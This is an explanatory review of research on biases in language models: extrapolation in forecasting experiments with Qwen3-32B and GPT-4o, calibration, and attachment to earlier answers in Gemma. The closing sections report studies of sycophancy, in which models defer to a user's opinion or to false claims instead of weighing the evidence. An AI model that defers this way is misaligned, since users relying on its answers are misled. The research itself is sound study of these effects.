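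Comprehension checks can change the task. When Hu and Lewis had models recite the last few letters before each answer, accuracy improved markedly, even in the weakest models. But reciting also let the models rehearse the letters, which people in an n-back experiment have no time to do. A less intrusive check is to list in advance the similar questions a model might be answering instead, and work out the answer to each. Suppose a model forecasts 115 for the company from the previous section, whose sales usually return to 100 and now stand at 110. The model may be projecting the rise, or it may have read the question as asking for a sales target. Naming the exact month and asking for the most likely figure would remove that doubt. If the forecast stays near 115 across paraphrases, repeated runs and newly generated sales records, it needs a cognitive explanation.

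## Why do models expect recent trends to continue?

Forecasting is a convenient way to test the four explanations against each other. Researchers can generate a series of numbers themselves, so they know the best possible forecast and can choose how long the effects of a shock last. When written as formulas, the explanations give different forecasts for the same series. In such experiments, people and several language models have made forecasts that stay too close to the latest figure, and the error is largest when that figure is a poor guide to the next one.

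### The explanations as formulas

Take the company from the earlier sections, whose sales usually return to 100 a month, and let x be the gap between the latest month's sales and that average. Sales of 110 give x = 10. In a simple series of this kind,

next x = ρx + shock.

The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for persistence, the share of a gap that carries over to the next month. The shock is random and averages zero, so the rational forecast is ρx. If ρ = 0, each month is independent of the last, and the latest gap doesn't help with forecasting. If ρ = 1, gaps don't tend to fade, and statisticians call the series a random walk. The company's justified forecast of 105 corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

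One formula for extrapolation has the forecaster assume the same persistence k for every series, whatever its true ρ:

forecast = kx.

For representativeness, economists use a formula called diagnostic expectations, which Pedro Bordalo and colleagues introduced in 2018. In this theory, an outcome is representative if the latest news has made it more likely than it was before, and people overestimate the chance of such outcomes. Guo (2026), in *On the Identification of Diagnostic Expectations*, gives the resulting forecast for a series like this one:

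forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − previous rational forecast).

Both rational forecasts are for the same month, and θ (theta) sets the strength of the distortion.

Limited attention can take the form of partial updating. The forecaster moves only a share m of the way from the old forecast to the new rational one:

forecast = old forecast + m × (rational forecast − old forecast).

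Now suppose x has been 0 for some time, so that every forecaster expects 0, and then jumps to 10. These are the next forecasts with k = 0.6, θ = 0.5 and m = 0.5:

| Forecaster | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 9 |
| Extrapolation (fixed persistence) | 6 | 6 |
| Representativeness (diagnostic expectations) | 0 | 13.5 |
| Limited attention (partial updating) | 0 | 4.5 |

When ρ = 0.9, the news justifies raising the forecast from 0 to 9. Diagnostic expectations raise it by one and a half times that amount, and partial updating raises it by half that amount. When ρ = 0, the news justifies no change, so neither forecast moves and both are correct. Only the forecaster who assumes a fixed persistence reacts, and that assumption causes overreaction at ρ = 0 and underreaction at ρ = 0.9.

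Each formula is only one version of its explanation. A fixed persistence below 1 can't produce the model's forecast of 115 for this company, or x = 15, because it always places the next value between the average and the latest one. But expecting half of the latest rise to repeat would give x = 15, and that is also extrapolation. Limited attention is even less specific, because it predicts no particular error until someone specifies which information gets too little weight. Neglecting the company's older figures makes the forecast too high, whereas partial updating gives too little weight to the new figure and makes the forecast too low.

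### Overconfidence and the width of the interval

Overconfidence may not change the forecast at all, in which case an experiment that collects only single-number forecasts can't detect it. Suppose the shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 20. A correct 80% interval then extends about 26 points (1.28 standard deviations) on either side of the forecast. A forecaster who believes the standard deviation is 10 will give the same forecast but an interval that extends only about 13 points on either side. Outcomes will fall inside that interval about 48% of the time instead of 80%.

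An interval that is too narrow doesn't prove that overconfidence is a separate process. In Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo's (2025) version of diagnostic expectations, one distortion makes forecasters overreact to news and also makes them too certain of their forecasts. If this account is right, a single distortion may cause both errors in a model. Overconfidence can also change the forecast itself, because someone who overrates the accuracy of a noisy report will react to it too strongly.

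### Measuring overreaction

In real data nobody knows the true ρ, so economists often use a test that needs only forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster predicts March sales in January and again in February. The revision is the February forecast minus the January forecast, and the error is the outcome minus the February forecast. Economists collect many such pairs and fit the line

error = a + b × revision.

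A negative b means outcomes tend to fall short of the forecast after an upward revision, so the forecaster overreacted to the news. A positive b means underreaction. For a rational forecaster, b is zero because the forecast already uses anything in the revision that could help predict the error.

Under the formulas above, the way b changes with persistence distinguishes the explanations better than its sign in any one series. In a long series, half updating gives b = 1 at any persistence above zero. Diagnostic expectations with θ = 0.5 give a b between −0.33 and −0.30 over the same range. With a fixed assumed persistence of 0.6, b rises from −0.74 at ρ = 0 to zero at ρ = 0.6 and 0.43 at ρ = 0.8.

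Random noise also makes b negative, which is a serious weakness of the test. If the February forecast happens to be too high, that raises the revision and lowers the error. When ρ = 0 and both forecasts are equally noisy, a forecaster who is right on average will have b = −0.5, which looks like strong overreaction.

### What people do

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) ran a forecasting experiment. They randomly assigned about 200 online participants to one of six series, with ρ equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The participants saw 40 past values on a graph and then made forecasts for 40 rounds. In each round they predicted the next two values, then saw the first of them.

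Because the experimenters knew the true persistence, ρ, they could measure overreaction without relying on b. If forecasts are 4.5 points higher on average when the latest value is 10 points higher, the implied persistence is 0.45. In the 2021 working version of the paper, Afrouzi and colleagues report an implied persistence of 0.45 when the true value was 0, 0.85 when it was 0.6, and close to 1 for the random walk. MIT students who understood this kind of series also overreacted, whether or not they knew they were looking at one.

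The simple formulas don't fit these results. If a model assumed a fixed persistence, its forecasts would imply the same persistence for every series. Diagnostic expectations predict no reaction when ρ = 0, and partial updating predicts underreaction.

Afrouzi and colleagues suggest that people have trouble judging the long-run average of the series. A forecaster who doesn't know the average has to use

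forecast = ρx + (1 − ρ) × believed average.

Estimating the average properly takes effort because it requires recalling or studying many old values, whereas the latest value is already in mind. Suppose the estimate gives equal weight to the latest value and the true average of 0. After a jump to 10, the believed average is 5, so the forecast is 5 when ρ = 0 and 9.5 when ρ = 0.9. These forecasts are too high by 5 points and 0.5 points, respectively. For a random walk, the forecast doesn't depend on the average, so the error disappears.

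A constant share of one half is a simplification. The share implied by the human figures is 45% at ρ = 0 and about 63% at ρ = 0.6. This rise makes sense if people look back less when the average matters less to the forecast. The full model allows for this because people in it weigh the benefit of further information against the effort it takes.

This explanation led to two new predictions. The first was that drawing participants' attention to the older values they neglect should reduce overreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues drew a red line at zero on the graph for one group, and required another group to click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Overreaction fell in both groups. The second prediction was that overreaction should last in forecasts further ahead. A forecaster who assumes a persistence of 0.6 expects only 0.8 of a 10-point gap to remain after five periods,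 so the overreaction should soon vanish, but it should last if the forecaster mistakenly believes the average is 5. In the experiment, overreaction was stronger at longer horizons. Both results favour limited attention to older information over a mistaken belief about persistence, at least in people.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less uniform. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that b was generally negative in professional forecasts of 22 economic and financial series, and more negative for less persistent ones. In analysts' forecasts of company sales, Afrouzi and colleagues found underreaction for most firms, though b was again lower where sales growth was less persistent. So a model that underreacts may be as human-like as one that overreacts.

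Forecasters also underreact to economy-wide shocks at first and overshoot later, according to *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). Cai (2025) points out in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* that one mistake can produce this sequence. If the effect of a shock builds up before it fades, forecasters who expect the current level to last will forecast too low at first and too high later.

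### The same experiment on Qwen3-32B

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in 2025. They used the same six levels of persistence and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. The model received the last 40 values as text and predicted the change to each of the next two values. They set it to always choose its highest-scoring token, which removes almost all variation between repeats of the same prompt. They collected 1,248 pairs of forecasts at each level of persistence.

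Gao and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the prompt, and then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 30,000 rounds of newly generated series, with the rational forecast as the correct answer. The fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones. The table shows b under all three conditions, along with the spread (standard deviation) of the model's forecasts of the next value. The last column shows the spread that rational forecasts would have, calculated from ρ and the size of the shocks.

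| ρ | b, original | b, with warning | b, fine-tuned | Spread, original | Spread, fine-tuned | Spread, rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
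| 1 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 | 164.3 | 157.1 | no fixed value |

Before fine-tuning, b was negative at every level of persistence and closest to zero for the random walk. Gao and colleagues conclude that Qwen overreacts as people do, most strongly when the series is least persistent.

None of the simple formulas fits both ends of this pattern. Partial updating gives a positive b, so it can't be the main process. Diagnostic expectations fail at ρ = 0, where the forecasts shouldn't move but had a spread of 18.9. Above zero, the formula fits the forecasts only if θ is about 0.8 at ρ = 0.2 and about 0.4 at ρ = 1, but θ is supposed to be a stable trait of the forecaster.

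A fixed assumed persistence fits better when ρ is low, but it doesn't explain the error at ρ = 1. If the model assumed a persistence of 1 and repeated the latest value, b would be −0.5 at ρ = 0, close to the actual −0.456. At ρ = 1, the series is a random walk and repeating the latest value is the right forecast, so b would be zero instead of −0.260. A mistaken average can't explain the error at ρ = 1 either, because the forecast for a random walk doesn't depend on the average.

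Noise fits b well. Adding enough random noise to rational forecasts to match the spread of Qwen's forecasts gives a b of −0.44 for ρ = 0 and −0.32 for ρ = 0.8, and the result is within 0.03 of the actual figure at all five levels of ρ below 1. Qwen gave nearly the same answer each time it saw the same prompt, so noise here would mean that its forecasts vary with irrelevant details of the series. But noise alone is probably not enough, because at ρ = 0.8 revisions would then account for about 17% of the variation in errors, and they accounted for only 12%. The most natural explanation is a mixture of noise and a pull towards the latest value. Implied persistence, the measure that Afrouzi and colleagues used for people, would separate the two, because noise that is unrelated to the latest value doesn't raise it, but Gao and colleagues report only b.

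The wording of the task may also contribute to the overreaction. Gao and colleagues asked for changes instead of levels because they believe people reading a graph start from the last point and judge the next movement. But when an unsure model answers with a small change, it has in effect forecast that the latest value will persist. Asking for the level in half of the prompts would show how much of the overreaction comes from this wording.

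The warning defined extrapolation bias as giving too much weight to recent data and too little to longer-term patterns, base rates (how common something is in general) or a possible return to earlier levels. That definition covers extrapolation, limited attention and a standard symptom of representativeness, so the warning's effect isn't evidence for one of them over the others. The warning helped least at ρ = 0, where the error was largest. The latest value should carry no weight there, but b barely changed. The biggest improvements came at ρ = 0.6 and above. For a random walk, the advice to consider a return to earlier levels is wrong, so part of the improvement there may be one error offsetting another. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference.

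After fine-tuning, b was statistically indistinguishable from zero at every level, and the spread of the forecasts was close to the rational figures. This shows that the model can do the task, but it is weak evidence about the original cause, because training on correct answers can replace any faulty procedure. Fine-tuning also fixed less than b suggests. At ρ = 0, the fine-tuned model's forecasts for two periods ahead averaged 6.0 with a spread of 12.1, although the right answer was always 0. The regression doesn't detect this because noise in the earlier forecast affects the revision but not the error, so it only pulls b towards zero.

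### Stock rankings by GPT-4o

Real share prices are a harder test because nobody knows the process that generates them. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the following week. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the last 12 weekly returns of the same ten stocks without their names and asked it to rank them. They estimated how much each past week's return affected a stock's predicted rank.

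A return one percentage point higher in the latest week raised GPT-4o's predicted rank by 0.39 places, but the same difference a week earlier raised it by only 0.03. For the human contestants, the figures were 0.13 and 0.02. When Chen and colleagues used each week's ranking instead of the returns, past rankings accounted for 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers. Almost all of that came from the latest week, so GPT-4o had largely copied that week's ranking.

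That was a poor strategy, because in the data the latest week's return had no clear relation to the next one, and the returns of the three weeks before had a slightly negative one. GPT-4o should have given last week's return very little weight. Diagnostic expectations would exaggerate a justified reaction, but hardly any reaction was justified here. They could explain the result only if GPT-4o also treated weekly returns as persistent, which would be enough to explain it without them.

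The prompt showed ten stocks over 12 weeks in a grid, and the model may simply have sorted the grid by its last column, which is a quick way to produce a ranking and requires no belief about trends. A second task suggests that sorting explains part of the result. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay flat over the next six months. This task gave the model nothing to sort, and the weights on past months declined much more gradually, from 9.2 for the latest to 5.4, 4.0 and 3.7 for the three before it. The latest month still had the largest weight, although none of the 12 months was clearly related to what the market did next.

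### What each variation tests

Chen and colleagues varied the prompts in several ways, and each variation bears on different explanations.

A test for memory compared newly built contests from before and after the end of GPT-4o's training data. If the model had relied on remembered share prices, its behaviour should have changed after that date. The weight on the latest week was 23.3 before and 25.6 after, so memory of the outcomes is an unlikely explanation. The comparison can't rule out a general habit learned from financial writing, because that habit would affect the model's answers in any period.

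They also relabelled the returns as quarterly changes in cash flow and left the numbers unchanged. The weight on the latest figure was 39.5, compared with 38.8 under the original label. This counts against the explanation that the word "returns" brings to mind a typical story about rising shares. But "cash flow" is also a financial term, and business stories often describe growing companies. A label such as "rainfall", or no label, would test representativeness better.

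Price charts had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o saw charts instead of a grid, it gave the latest week a weight of 6.3 and the week before a weight of 5.0, so the ratio fell from about 13 to about 1.3. A fixed belief about how long returns persist shouldn't depend on the format. Limited attention could explain the change, because a chart shows the whole period at once, while a grid makes it easy to focus on the last column. But GPT-4o may also read charts imprecisely, which could flatten the weights by itself. Past returns accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in its chart-based rankings.

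In the variation closest to the formulas, GPT-4o forecast simulated market returns whose persistence ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. At −0.9, a low return tends to follow a high one. GPT-4o's weight on the latest month was 5.9 at −0.9, 6.4 at zero and 6.6 at 0.9, with no clear trend in between. Chen and colleagues call this pattern human-like, because a constant reaction is further from the correct one when persistence is low. But GPT-4o's reaction hardly changed, whereas people's implied persistence rose from 0.45 to about 1 across the series in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment. On this evidence, GPT-4o is closer than people are to a forecaster who assumes a fixed persistence.

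The simulation has two limitations. With only twelve observations, estimates of persistence are typically off by about 0.3 when the true value is zero, so even a careful forecaster could confuse 0 with 0.3, though not −0.9 with 0.9. The three possible answers (up, flat or down) also don't show how far the model expects the market to move.

Corrections to the prompt had modest effects. In the market task, GPT-4o's weight on the latest month was 9.2 with the original prompt and 9.1 when Chen and colleagues told it to think step by step. A request to avoid human biases raised the weight to 9.7, and a request to apply an appropriate model lowered it to 7.6. That last request also raised the weight on the month before from 5.4 to 6.6, which is consistent with a shift of attention towards older data, but both changes are small compared with their margins of error. The most effective correction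 told GPT-4o that investors tend to expect trends to continue and are usually wrong, and asked it to consider whether the pattern would reverse. This lowered the weight on the latest month to 6.2, about a third below the original.

A correction that works this way gives the model a reason to lower its forecast after a rise. The forecast would fall whether the original error came from extrapolation or neglected data, so the correction doesn't identify the cause. A better test would draw attention to older figures without any advice on how to use them, as Afrouzi and colleagues did when they had people click on an old value.

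*ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a January 2026 talk by Clifton Green on this research, concludes that effective correction probably requires changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues tried fine-tuning Qwen on monthly returns of S&P 500 companies. Before fine-tuning, its forecast rose by 0.39 points for each extra point of return in the latest month, while the actual return fell by 0.05 points. After it was fine-tuned on real outcomes from 2001 to 2011, its forecasts for 2016 to 2024 fell by 0.12 points for each extra point. The model no longer extrapolated, but its forecasts overstated the actual reversal.

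### Good news, bad news and intervals

All of the formulas treat good and bad news alike, so a fall of 10 should lower a forecast by as much as a rise of 10 raises it. Human contestants on Forcerank reacted almost twice as strongly to a loss in the latest week as to a gain, while GPT-4o reacted slightly more strongly to gains. But in the 720 experiments on economic expectations in *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026), GPT-4o reacted about twice as strongly to negative shocks as to positive ones. Whether the model reacts more to good or bad news therefore seems to depend on the task. In either case, the weight it gives to recent news can't fully explain its forecasts.

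Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o is overconfident. They gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for randomly chosen stocks and asked for an expected return, a low value with a 10% chance of a worse result, and a high value with a 10% chance of a better one. The actual return should fall between the low and high values 80% of the time, but in 485 usable answers it did so 69.3% of the time. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have contained it 78.0% of the time. GPT-4o still did far better than the American chief financial officers in an earlier survey, whose 80% intervals for the stock market contained the outcome only 36% of the time.

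Only the upper end of GPT-4o's interval was wrong, whereas a general underestimate of risk, like the halved standard deviation in the earlier example, should pull in both ends. The model's low values averaged −10.8%, almost the same as the past data (−10.7%), but its high values averaged 10.3% when the data supported 14.1%. As a result, 19.3% of outcomes were above the interval and 11.4% were below it. Yet the model's expected returns were too high, averaging 2.0% a month compared with 1.4% in the data it had just seen.

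The model seems to underestimate the very large gains that individual stocks occasionally make. It may have given too little weight to a few extreme months, which would be limited attention. Or it may have assumed a typical symmetrical distribution, which would be closer to representativeness. Its average low and high values are almost equally far from zero, as symmetry would predict. Researchers could test the two explanations by pointing out the largest past gains in the prompt, or by giving the model data with rare large losses instead. If it assumes symmetry, the error should move to the lower end when the data contain rare large losses. Chen and colleagues tried more general corrections, such as first asking the model to imagine a full range of outcomes, and these raised coverage to 71.9% at most.

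### Results from other models

Chen and colleagues repeated the market task with three other models. The weight on the latest month was 8.9 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 10.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 9.2 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025 and the newest of the four, reacted most strongly to the latest month. Both o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so a chain of thought doesn't by itself remove the error.

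Bini and colleagues gave language models the task from Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment and found that larger models forecast more rationally. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they class as small, forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence. These models saw the series as a graph, as people had in the original experiment, and the prompt told them that it was a stable random process. Qwen received numbers and had to predict changes. The larger models may have done better than Qwen because of their size or because their version of the task was easier. Running both versions on the same model would show which.

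None of these experiments includes a leading model from 2026. A current model might avoid the error by calculating the persistence from the past values, if its chain of thought is long enough or it can run code. To test whether it does so without being asked, researchers could give it series with several levels of persistence, request forecasts one and ten periods ahead, and add a neutral reminder of the older values to half of the prompts. If the model assumes a fixed persistence, its overreaction should remain despite the reminder but fade at the longer horizon. If it neglects the older values, the overreaction should go away with the reminder but not fade at the longer horizon.

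## Is the model overconfident, or attached to the answer it gave?

Researchers use the word "overconfidence" for several different errors. One is giving intervals that are too narrow, as GPT-4o did in its forecasts in the previous section. Another is putting too high a probability on an answer, and a third is refusing to revise an answer when new evidence justifies it. These errors can occur separately. A model that is 95% sure of answers of which only 70% are right may still change its answer at the first objection, while a model that reports a sensible 75% confidence may ignore strong evidence against its answer.

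Resistance to new evidence isn't always an error either. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. One observer has seen 1 head in 2 tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40, so both put the chance of heads at 50%. After one more head, the standard Bayesian estimate, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), rises to 60% for the first observer but only 51% for the second. Researchers need to know how much new evidence should change a model's answer before they call its resistance an error.

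### How researchers measure confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 5 points.

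This measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also gives a perfect score to a model that reports 75% confidence every time and is right 75% of the time, even though that confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

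Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from the logits of the possible answers. If the logit for "a" is 4 higher than the logit for "b", the standard formula gives "a" a probability of 98%. These probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers may first divide the logits by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 3.3, the same gap gives 77%. They choose the temperature that best matches confidence to accuracy on a separate set of questions.

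Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence and confidence from logits measure partly different things. Four models answered questions and rated their confidence, and only later had to choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, confidence from logits was higher for the right one 62 to 80% of the time, and stated confidence was higher for it 51 to 68% of the time. Chance would give 50%. In most cases, stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better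 than it predicted whether the answer was right. High stated confidence may therefore partly reflect the attachment that researchers want to separate from overconfidence.

Question difficulty also affects whether a model looks overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. Random noise could produce some of this pattern, because it pulls high probabilities down and low ones up. Overconfidence on hard questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is overconfident in general.

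### An experiment that hides the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues designed an experiment that separates overconfidence from attachment to an earlier answer (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, 2025). They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, on 2,000 questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Gemma gets about 76% of such questions right.

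After Gemma answered, a second prompt repeated the question and introduced a fictional adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, opposed it, or was blanked out. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma has no memory of its answer beyond the text in the prompt, so hiding the answer removes it completely, which would be impossible with a person.

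The design separates four explanations:

| Explanation | Answer hidden, no advice | Answer shown, no advice | Opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General overconfidence | Confidence too high | Confidence equally high | Too little change in both conditions |
| Attachment to its own choice | No error | Confidence rises | Too little change when the answer is shown |
| Copying | No error | Confidence rises | Repeats the answer on display, right or wrong |
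| Deference to criticism | No error | No error | Too much change, mainly when the answer is shown |

Deference to criticism should be strongest when Gemma can see its answer, because otherwise the prompt doesn't show that the adviser disagrees with it.

### What Gemma did

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. Most of this difference came from trials with opposing advice, where Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with its answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. When the advice agreed or was blank, Gemma never changed an answer that was shown. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, it switched in roughly 12% of trials, which is the noise to expect from asking the same question twice.

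Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence from the logits, with a temperature of 3.3. They tracked Gemma's confidence in its first choice, even if Gemma later switched, and compared it with the confidence Bayes' rule would give based on Gemma's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows the average difference, with positive numbers for overconfidence and negative numbers for underconfidence.

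| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agreeing | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agreeing | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

Kumaran and colleagues describe Gemma 3 12B as almost perfectly calibrated in the hidden baseline (0.001). But that figure compares Gemma's confidence with its own earlier confidence, so it only shows that asking again didn't change its confidence on average. Gemma's raw probabilities were too extreme, which is why they needed a temperature well above 1. General overconfidence therefore can't explain the gap between the hidden and shown conditions, but the experiment doesn't show that Gemma is free of it.

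With the answer shown and no advice, Gemma's confidence was too high by 0.210. It had received no new information, so this is the clearest sign of a choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option because you have already chosen it. The larger Gemma 3 27B shows why the hidden condition matters. Under opposing advice with the answer shown, its confidence looked almost perfectly rational, with an average error of only 0.007, but the other rows suggest that two large errors cancelled out, because seeing its answer raised its confidence and the advice lowered it too much.

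### What the advice was worth

Suppose Gemma has confidence c in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy r picks the other option. Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r].

With c = 0.8 and r = 0.7, this is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. Gemma should be less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, Gemma's confidence should have risen to 0.90.

With the answer hidden, Gemma's reaction to opposing advice was on average 2.58 times as large as Bayes' rule justifies, compared with about 1.1 times for agreeing advice. In this example, a reaction 2.58 times as large as justified would lower Gemma's confidence from 0.80 to 0.37, and it would switch answers.

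Part of this asymmetry comes from the scale, because a confidence of 0.8 has far more room to fall than to rise. Suppose Gemma overweighted all advice equally in log-odds, by just enough to produce the fall to 0.37. Agreeing advice would then raise its confidence to about 0.97, only 1.6 times the justified increase. So equal overweighting would look unequal on this measure, though the predicted 1.6 in this example is still well above the 1.1 that Kumaran and colleagues found.

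The confidence at which Gemma switched answers is more informative. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so the thresholds for advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% should be 50%, 60% and 70%. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched half the time at confidences of 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-option question is no better than chance, so its advice should have had no effect. Exaggerating the adviser's accuracy in proportion can't explain this, because there was no accuracy above chance to exaggerate. Merely mentioning the other option seems to have made Gemma more likely to switch.

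### Copying and ownership

Kumaran and colleagues used an easier task, picking the even number out of two, to test whether Gemma was only repeating the answer on display. In some trials they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. If Gemma were only copying, it would have kept the planted answer as often as its own. But it changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own 8.8% of the time, so it must have processed the question again.

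This rules out blind copying, but a weaker tendency to repeat the earlier answer could still explain the original result. Parity is so easy that a correct calculation would override this tendency, but Gemma is often unsure about latitudes, so even a slight tendency could decide its answer. Gemma also kept the planted answer in about a quarter of trials. Those trials included advice that supported it, so repetition may not be the only reason Gemma kept it.

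Another control tested whether Gemma had stuck with its visible answers more often in the original experiment because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network. Gemma answered questions about invented cities using a list of 400 latitudes in the prompt, so all the facts it needed were there too. It still changed its answer less often when that answer was shown (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

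In the control for ownership, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The effect of showing the answer disappeared. Gemma's final answer differed from the first in 31.3% of trials where the first answer was hidden and 33.2% of trials where it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own. This result also counts against copying, because a model that repeats whatever it sees should repeat another model's answer too. But this prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, so Gemma may have ignored the answer for that reason rather than because it came from another model.

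### One process or two?

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a model becomes more confident when it can see its earlier answer, and that contradictory information lowers its confidence too much whether or not that answer is visible. They fitted a formula with separate weights for these effects to factual questions with four options. The formula also closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on mathematics problems, so the pattern is not limited to questions about latitude.

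The balance between the two effects varies considerably between models. Without advice, showing GPT-4o its answer cut its changes of mind from 35.2% to 0.7%. With opposing advice, showing the answer cut them only from 87.9% to 83.8% in GPT-4o, but from 81.8% to 36.2% in the reasoning model o1-preview. The account can describe all these results, but it doesn't predict which effect will be stronger in a new model.

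A single process could produce much of the same pattern. If a model gives extra weight to any answer that appears in the prompt, seeing its own answer will raise its confidence and seeing the other option will lower it, even when the adviser is no more accurate than chance. The ownership control is the main evidence against this simpler account, but it changed both the source of the first answer and its stated accuracy. A better version would keep the stated accuracy the same in every prompt and change only whether the answer came from Gemma or another model. If ownership matters, the boost in confidence should occur only for Gemma's own answer.

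### Deference or misjudged evidence

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of sound judgement, is an obvious rival explanation for the overreaction to opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may contribute, but they reject sycophancy as the full explanation. It should also make models overweight advice that agrees with them, and it can't explain why models are less likely to change an answer when they can see it. It also fits poorly with Gemma reacting most when its first answer was hidden, since nothing then showed it that the advice contradicted that answer. The advice also came from another model, not from the user.

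A rational listener also moves towards a stated opinion, because opinions are evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates this from deference by asking the model for the same probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion held by a named third party, and with the same opinion held by the user. The shift caused by the third party's opinion estimates how much the model treats an opinion as information, and any further shift when the user holds it suggests deference.

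The results vary greatly between models. In GPT-4o-mini, a third party's opinion moved the answer by 0.323 in log-odds, and attributing the opinion to the user added 0.075. Near a probability of 50%, these are about 8 and 2 percentage points. Both shifts were small in Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.083 and 0.069). In the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, a third party's opinion moved the answer slightly away from that opinion (−0.079), but attributing it to the user added 0.624 in the opinion's favor, or about 15 points near 50%. Deference to the user therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation for some small models and a minor part for others.

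Atwell and colleagues also calculated what each model should have concluded from its own estimates of the evidence. The user's opinion usually increased a model's error when the model had already updated too much, and usually reduced it when the model had updated too little. A model can therefore be sycophantic even if its Bayesian error falls. The benchmark also doesn't treat the user's opinion as evidence, so it counts even a justified reaction to that opinion as a departure from the rational answer.

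*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions the models normally answer correctly, adding a false claim to each question and varying the claim's source. Claims attributed to experts and reference works changed the models' answers far more often than claims from the user, and sources with higher stated accuracy had more influence. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. But an unsupported claim had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than when it came from an ordinary third party.

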